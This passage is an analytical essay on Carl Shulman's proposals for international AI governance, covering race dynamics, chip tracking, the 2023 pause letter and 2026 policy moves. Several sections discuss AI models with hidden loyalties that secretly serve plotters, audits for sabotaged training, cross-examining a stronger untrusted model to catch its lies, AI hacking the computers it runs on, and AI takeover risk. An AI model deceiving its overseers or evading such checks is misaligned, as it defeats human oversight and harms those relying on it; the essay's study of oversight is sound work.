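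A shared training recipe might suit a few great powers that would soon have such systems anyway. It would be expensive for a small ally to use, because the ally would need its own chips and electricity. It would not help an opposition party much, because the party could train a clean copy and still not know whether the army's copy was clean.

Shulman proposes that allies put their own staff in the leading AI country's data centres. His example is the Netherlands, which makes the lithography machines needed for the most advanced chips but depends on American companies for the leading AI models. In return for the machines, the Dutch could ask for assurances that American AI won't take part in breaking treaties, and for the right to have people present to check. They would also need their own AI expertise, or their staff wouldn't know what to look for.

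Wiblin asked what would stop the United States from changing the model once it had a decisive advantage. Shulman mostly discussed how to verify a model's loyalties, which doesn't fully answer the objection. Staff on site might notice a switch, especially if hardware tracking showed which chips were in use, but they couldn't prevent one. The host could also expel them, though that would at least be a clear warning. The warning would be most useful while the Dutch could still respond by withholding machines the Americans needed. Once American factories could make their own, it would come too late to be much use.

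Within a country, opposition parties could have people they trust help build and audit the models. Shulman says most voters couldn't understand the source code and weights even if they had them, so they have to rely on somebody they trust. He mentions Elon Musk's Grok, which conservatives might believe more readily than a model built by their political opponents, especially if it told them true things they didn't want to hear. That trust could help voters agree on facts, but it is a poor guide to whether a model has hidden loyalties, because a company can share its customers' politics and still build a system that serves the company first.

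Shulman hopes that AI systems would report illegal reprogramming. In a joint project, they could also report attempts to steal the AI. They would need a secure way to reach someone with the power to intervene. They would also have to be loyal already, since a system that secretly served the plotters would not report them. Reports are therefore more useful for catching later tampering than for showing that a system was sound to begin with. Having systems from different developers monitor one another would help, though somebody would have to investigate the false alarms.

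### When the leader won't share its model

Shulman thinks this problem would be fairly easy if the science of AI were settled, because every country could train its own AI advisers from textbook knowledge. It is harder before then, when one country or company is well ahead. Suppose the leader offers its rivals a deal that includes safety standards and a share of the proceeds. The rivals can't judge the leader's AI without access to it, but the leader won't hand over the model because it is most of the leader's bargaining power. The leader would also have good reason to worry about theft, since Shulman describes weights of hundreds of gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive.

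His most original proposal is that a country that was behind in AI could put questions to the leading country's model and use its own weaker but trusted model to cross-examine the answers. This could work because checking an answer is often easier than finding it. Someone who could never work out the two prime factors of a very large number can still confirm them by multiplying. The stronger model would have to follow rules that make lying difficult, such as stating its predictions before an experiment, having the experiment filmed and keeping its answers consistent.

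The parties could test these rules beforehand by rewarding an AI for getting lies past them. If the lies failed and honest answers got through, the weaker side could learn a lot from a model it didn't trust. But it could run its own tests only with the models it had, and rules that catch their lies might not catch those of a much stronger model. *AuditBench* offers little reassurance, because its auditor was newer and generally more capable than the models it investigated, while in Shulman's case the auditor would be weaker.

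Cross-examination should work best on questions whose answers break into steps that the weaker model can verify. For example, it might settle whether a proposed limit on drone factories would prevent a surprise attack. It is much less suited to questions about loyalty, because a model's answer about what it would do in a coup contains no steps to check. The leader's model could help search its own training records, and inspectors could confirm any sabotage it reported. If it reported none, they would learn very little. Shulman claims only that the method might close some of the gap, perhaps on a few critical questions.

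A leader could still allow a fairly thorough audit without handing over the model. The most successful tools that Sheshadri and colleagues tested worked without access to the weights and required only more control over the model's input than an ordinary chat window provides. The leader could offer that control on its own computers, with foreign inspectors in the room. The inspectors would then have to make sure that the model they were questioning was the one the leader's army would use.

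## What international agreements does he favour, and why not an early pause?

Foreign inspectors can enter a data centre only if its government agrees. Shulman thinks rival blocs have good reason to make such agreements while none of them knows who will win. Each bloc fears being helpless more than it wants to dominate, so a decent share of the gains should look better than gambling on victory.

As an invented example, suppose each of two blocs values dominance at 100, a fair share at 80 and helplessness at 0. If each has an even chance of winning, the race is worth 50 to each of them and the deal is worth 80. Adding a 10% risk that the race ends in an AI disaster, which is worth 0 to both, lowers the race's value to 45.

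A bloc should prefer the deal even if being cheated would leave it helpless, as long as it puts the chance of being cheated below about 44%. Overconfidence is a greater danger to the deal than distrust. A bloc that thinks it has a 90% chance of winning values the race at 81, slightly more than the deal. If both blocs think so, they will race, although they can't both be right. The weaker side could offer the leader more than an equal share, but as the gap grows it has less to offer and less power to punish a broken promise. Shulman therefore wants the deals made early, before everyone sees the prize and there is "a mad scramble for it".

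Good evidence about the risk of disaster would also help governments cooperate. Shulman told Patel that if going slower could avert a 10% risk of catastrophe, it would clearly be worth letting an intelligence explosion take one to three years instead of a few months. If researchers could show that an AI was planning to seize power, each government would be more worried and more willing to believe that the other was worried too. But cooperation could break down as safety improved, because governments tend to treat a 1% risk as zero.

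### The danger of racing

Shulman has worked on this problem since at least 2009. Some people at the time wanted regulation to slow AI down, and others replied that competition between countries would defeat it, as it had defeated efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. *Arms control and intelligence explosions* (Shulman 2009) examined how AI differs from the nuclear case. Shulman and Armstrong (2011) concluded that states had more to gain from controlling AI than from controlling nuclear weapons, because a lead of a few months could be decisive and the research itself could cause a catastrophe. They also concluded that AI would be harder to control, because the research needed only skilled people and computers, so inspectors would have no uranium or centrifuges to look for. A country that cheated in secret might also become too strong to punish.

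*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a small mathematical model of the danger. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a number μ, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

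Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. If e is 0, the team doesn't care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. A high μ means skill matters much more than cutting corners.

If n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, even their own, they all choose the same safety level s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the team gains εes/μ from the cut. It also loses ε/n, because disaster becomes more likely in the cases where it would have won anyway. The teams settle on the safety level where the gain equals the loss, which is s = μ/(en), or on complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With two teams, full enmity (e = 1) and μ = 1, safety is one half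 and the chance of disaster is 50%.

The paper has similar formulas for teams that know more. With μ = 1, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, e = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 teams, e = 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 teams, e = 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

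More enmity between teams always makes disaster more likely, and adding teams usually does too. Adding teams can lower the risk when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that teams are safest when they don't know any team's capability, including their own.

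That seems to count against Shulman's later proposals, since inspections and hardware tracking would show rivals how close the race is. But openness can be worthwhile if it comes with a shared stake in the result. In the model, two teams that are bitter enemies and know nothing about each other have a 50% chance of disaster. If they halve their enmity and learn everything about each other, the chance falls to 42%. With five teams, the same changes lower it from 80% to 67%. The teams in the model also can't make agreements, which inspections are mainly meant to make possible. These percentages aren't forecasts, because the model assumes that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster.

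### What the Dutch should ask for

Shulman thinks the Netherlands should use its chip-making machines to bargain for more than access to American data centres. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the most advanced machines, and American export controls on chips work much better with Dutch cooperation. He told 80,000 Hours that in return the Dutch should get assurances, perhaps in a treaty, that they will share in the benefits of AI and that American systems won't interfere in their elections. They should also get a promise that the United States won't use a lead in AI to take the oceans and space for itself.

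The promise about resources is probably the easiest to check, since satellites could detect floating solar farms, while successful interference in an election might look like ordinary politics. Sharing the benefits would require a formula. If waste heat limits industry on Earth, Shulman suggests giving states heat quotas based on population, past economic contribution or a mix of the two. By his figures, Singapore has about 8,000 people per square kilometre and Australia has two or three, so dividing the quotas by land area would give each Australian more than 2,000 times as much as each Singaporean, whereas dividing them by population would give everyone the same amount.

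Dutch leverage is weaker than the example suggests. ASML relies on American suppliers, and its San Diego subsidiary makes the light sources for its machines, so the US government could threaten to cut off ASML's supplies. The Dutch would have more leverage if they bargained together with Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, which are also essential to making chips.

Existing law wouldn't protect them much either. Shulman's phrase for space, "the common heritage of mankind", comes from the Moon Agreement of 1979, which calls for countries to share the benefits of mining. The United States, Russia and China never joined that agreement. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 instead uses the phrase "the province of all mankind", which mostly means that every country is free to go to space.

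Article II of the 1967 treaty rules out gaining territory by use or occupation as well as by a claim of sovereignty, so a country that covered the Moon with robots wouldn't own it. But it might not need to, because American law has let companies own what they extract in space since 2015. The treaty also requires states to consult others before doing anything that might seriously interfere with other states' activities, which would favour whoever arrived first. And any state can leave on one year's notice, which is about as long as the lead that worries Shulman.

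Similarly, no state can claim sovereignty over international waters, but the law of the sea allows states to build installations there. A useful new agreement would have to divide the resources themselves, or limit how much any one state could use.

### Why track chips years ahead?

Governments can't limit advanced AI unless they know where the chips are. In 2011 Shulman and Armstrong thought verification would require extremely intrusive monitoring of scientists and computers. Verification looks somewhat easier now, because the leading AI models depend on huge data centres full of chips from a few manufacturers. Shulman wants governments to set up hardware tracking, which wouldn't commit them to slowing anything down but would let them regulate later if the evidence justifies it.

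He told 80,000 Hours that this has to happen years in advance. Once AI automates AI research, the time software takes to double in capability might fall from a year to three months, or even one month. Treaties take far longer. Countries negotiated the Chemical Weapons Convention for more than a decade before they began signing it in January 1993, and it took effect in April 1997. If software capability doubled every three months, it would double 16 times in four years, increasing more than 65,000-fold.

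Chips are also hard to find once they have been sold. If the world's stock of AI chips doubled every year, chips sold before tracking began would make up half of the total after one year, but only an eighth after three. Starting to track chips early therefore leaves a cheater with far fewer to hide.

Better software makes tracking less useful over time. Shulman pointed out that some AI systems matched earlier ones with a hundredth of the computation. A treaty that at first covered only giant data centres would have to cover smaller and smaller ones.

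### The 2023 pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Shulman did not sign it, but he supported a later statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

Shulman told 80,000 Hours that his main reason was that delay is worth much more when progress is fastest. If software takes a year to double, a six-month pause delays about a 1.4-fold improvement. If it doubles every month, the same pause delays a 64-fold improvement. During that fast period, AI might also be able to hack the computers it runs on or threaten nuclear deterrence, so extra months of safety work would matter most then. He also expects much more political support for a pause once AI's abilities are obvious.

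He also thought that a voluntary pause would favour the least cautious, because the companies most worried about AI would stop while the others caught up. The same would happen between countries, especially since the pause proposed in the letter covered only training and would have let everyone keep building chip factories and data centres. A smaller lead would leave the more careful side with less time for safety work later.

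In a written comment that Wiblin summarised during the interview, Shulman also argued that people who worry about AI have limited influence, and that a moratorium would infuriate those who don't worry while adding little safety. He would rather use that influence to get more research on alignment (making AI reliably pursue its intended goals) and to give governments the power to stop companies from neglecting safety.

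He ranked the ways the most dangerous period could go, from best to worst:

1. An international deal regulates the pace of progress.
2. Large blocs race, but the leader is far enough ahead to spend six or twelve months on safety instead of two.
3. Private companies race each other closely, with nobody in control.

The middle option, a wide lead, fits badly with the rest of his thinking. It gives the leader time to be careful, but also brings the leader closer to a decisive advantage and makes it less willing to bargain. Nobody could force the leader to spend that time on safety. A wide lead is probably still better than a close race between companies, but only if the leader's own government is under control.

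### The case for slowing down sooner

Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, had made the opposing case a few months before the letter. In *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022), she argued that people concerned about AI had been too quick to dismiss slowing it down. Societies have often held back valuable technologies. For example, American regulators stopped human trials of strep A vaccines for decades, and biologists once agreed to a moratorium on some genetic research.

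Shulman's objection to the comparison with nuclear power applies here too, because giving up those technologies left no country militarily helpless. Biological weapons are a closer comparison, and their history supports his insistence on verification. The 1972 convention banning them had no inspections. The Soviet Union joined it but secretly kept a programme that, Shulman told Patel, involved about 50,000 people.

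Grace's other argument is stronger. If whoever builds advanced AI first is likely to be destroyed by it, there is little reason to want to be first. In the invented example above, a 10% risk of disaster still left the race attractive to a very confident bloc. At a 50% risk, even a bloc certain to win would value the race at only 50, well below the 80 it could get from a deal. Shulman takes the risk of an AI takeover seriously but doesn't think it is the most likely outcome, which partly explains why he sees more danger in falling behind.

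Waiting could also make a pause harder to enforce. Researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published a draft treaty in November 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. It would have the United States and China lead a coalition to limit the scale of AI training, ban dangerous research and track chips. The researchers think that the treaty would work technically if countries adopted it now, but that advances in AI could weaken it. They also admit that the political will doesn't exist.

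RAND's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) describes traditional arms control as a poor fit for AGI and suggests alternatives such as an "AI cartel". A cartel in which a small group of producers limited output and shared the profits would be fairly close to Shulman's idea of a deal.

Shulman was probably right about the 2023 letter, since six months of voluntary restraint would have achieved little. His objections are much weaker against a binding treaty, and he said he might feel differently about one if all the great powers supported it. The main disagreement is over how long it is safe to wait before negotiating.

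### Has the moment come?

Shulman would save a pause for when AI is close to fully automating AI research. The Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* quotes a July warning from leading technologists that "they could be close to automating AI research". The companies' own figures on this are mixed.

OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, without help, about 46% of the research tasks given to them that would take a person two to four hours. In March the figure was 23%. If all research consisted of such tasks and the agents did their share instantly, researchers would work about 1.85 times as fast, close to the doubling that Shulman treats as the important threshold. The real gain must be smaller, because researchers choose which tasks to hand over, have to deal with the failures and also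 work on much longer projects. Success rates ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

Google DeepMind reported in October 2026 that AI had not significantly sped up its progress, even though AI wrote most of its production code (Decrypt, *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet…*, 2026). People still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. But in an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026).

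Full automation has probably not arrived yet, but there may be little time left to prepare for it. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, 15 months from now. If it succeeds, governments that start preparing now will have far less time than the Chemical Weapons Convention took to come into force.

The United States' lead over China gives it some room to be careful. Epoch AI estimated in November 2026 that one of China's largest AI data centres, Huawei's site in Horinger, has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. This comparison covers only two sites, and 14 times the computing capacity doesn't make models 14 times as capable. The best Chinese models with downloadable weights are only some months behind the best American ones. Still, the gap in computing suggests that a short American delay would be less risky than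 Shulman feared. The closest race now is among American companies, which is the situation he ranked last, and the US government could regulate it without waiting for China.

### What governments have done

Shulman welcomed President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which required companies to tell the government about their most powerful new models. He liked that it let officials anticipate new developments without slowing companies down. President Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office.

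The order would have needed updating anyway, because it initially applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026 were trained with fewer, including some that advanced the frontier. The Commerce Department could have lowered the threshold, but any rule based only on computation will miss more models as software improves.

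The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, 2026, fills part of the gap. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) have agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by January 31, 2027 (Reuters, *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, 2026). Common standards could make the race between companies less reckless. But the commitments are voluntary, and the companies hire the auditors themselves, whereas Shulman wants opposition parties and foreign allies involved.

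Britain's proposal is closer to what Shulman had in mind. On November 30, 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said Britain would use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The G20 includes the United States and China, the most important rivals. To do what Shulman wants, the compact would also need hardware tracking and rules for dividing the oceans and space. Those parts would probably need a separate treaty, because the G20 works by consensus and can't enforce its decisions. The Netherlands isn't a G20 member and would have to rely on the European Union to represent it. It might do better to bargain directly with Washington while American companies still need ASML's machines.
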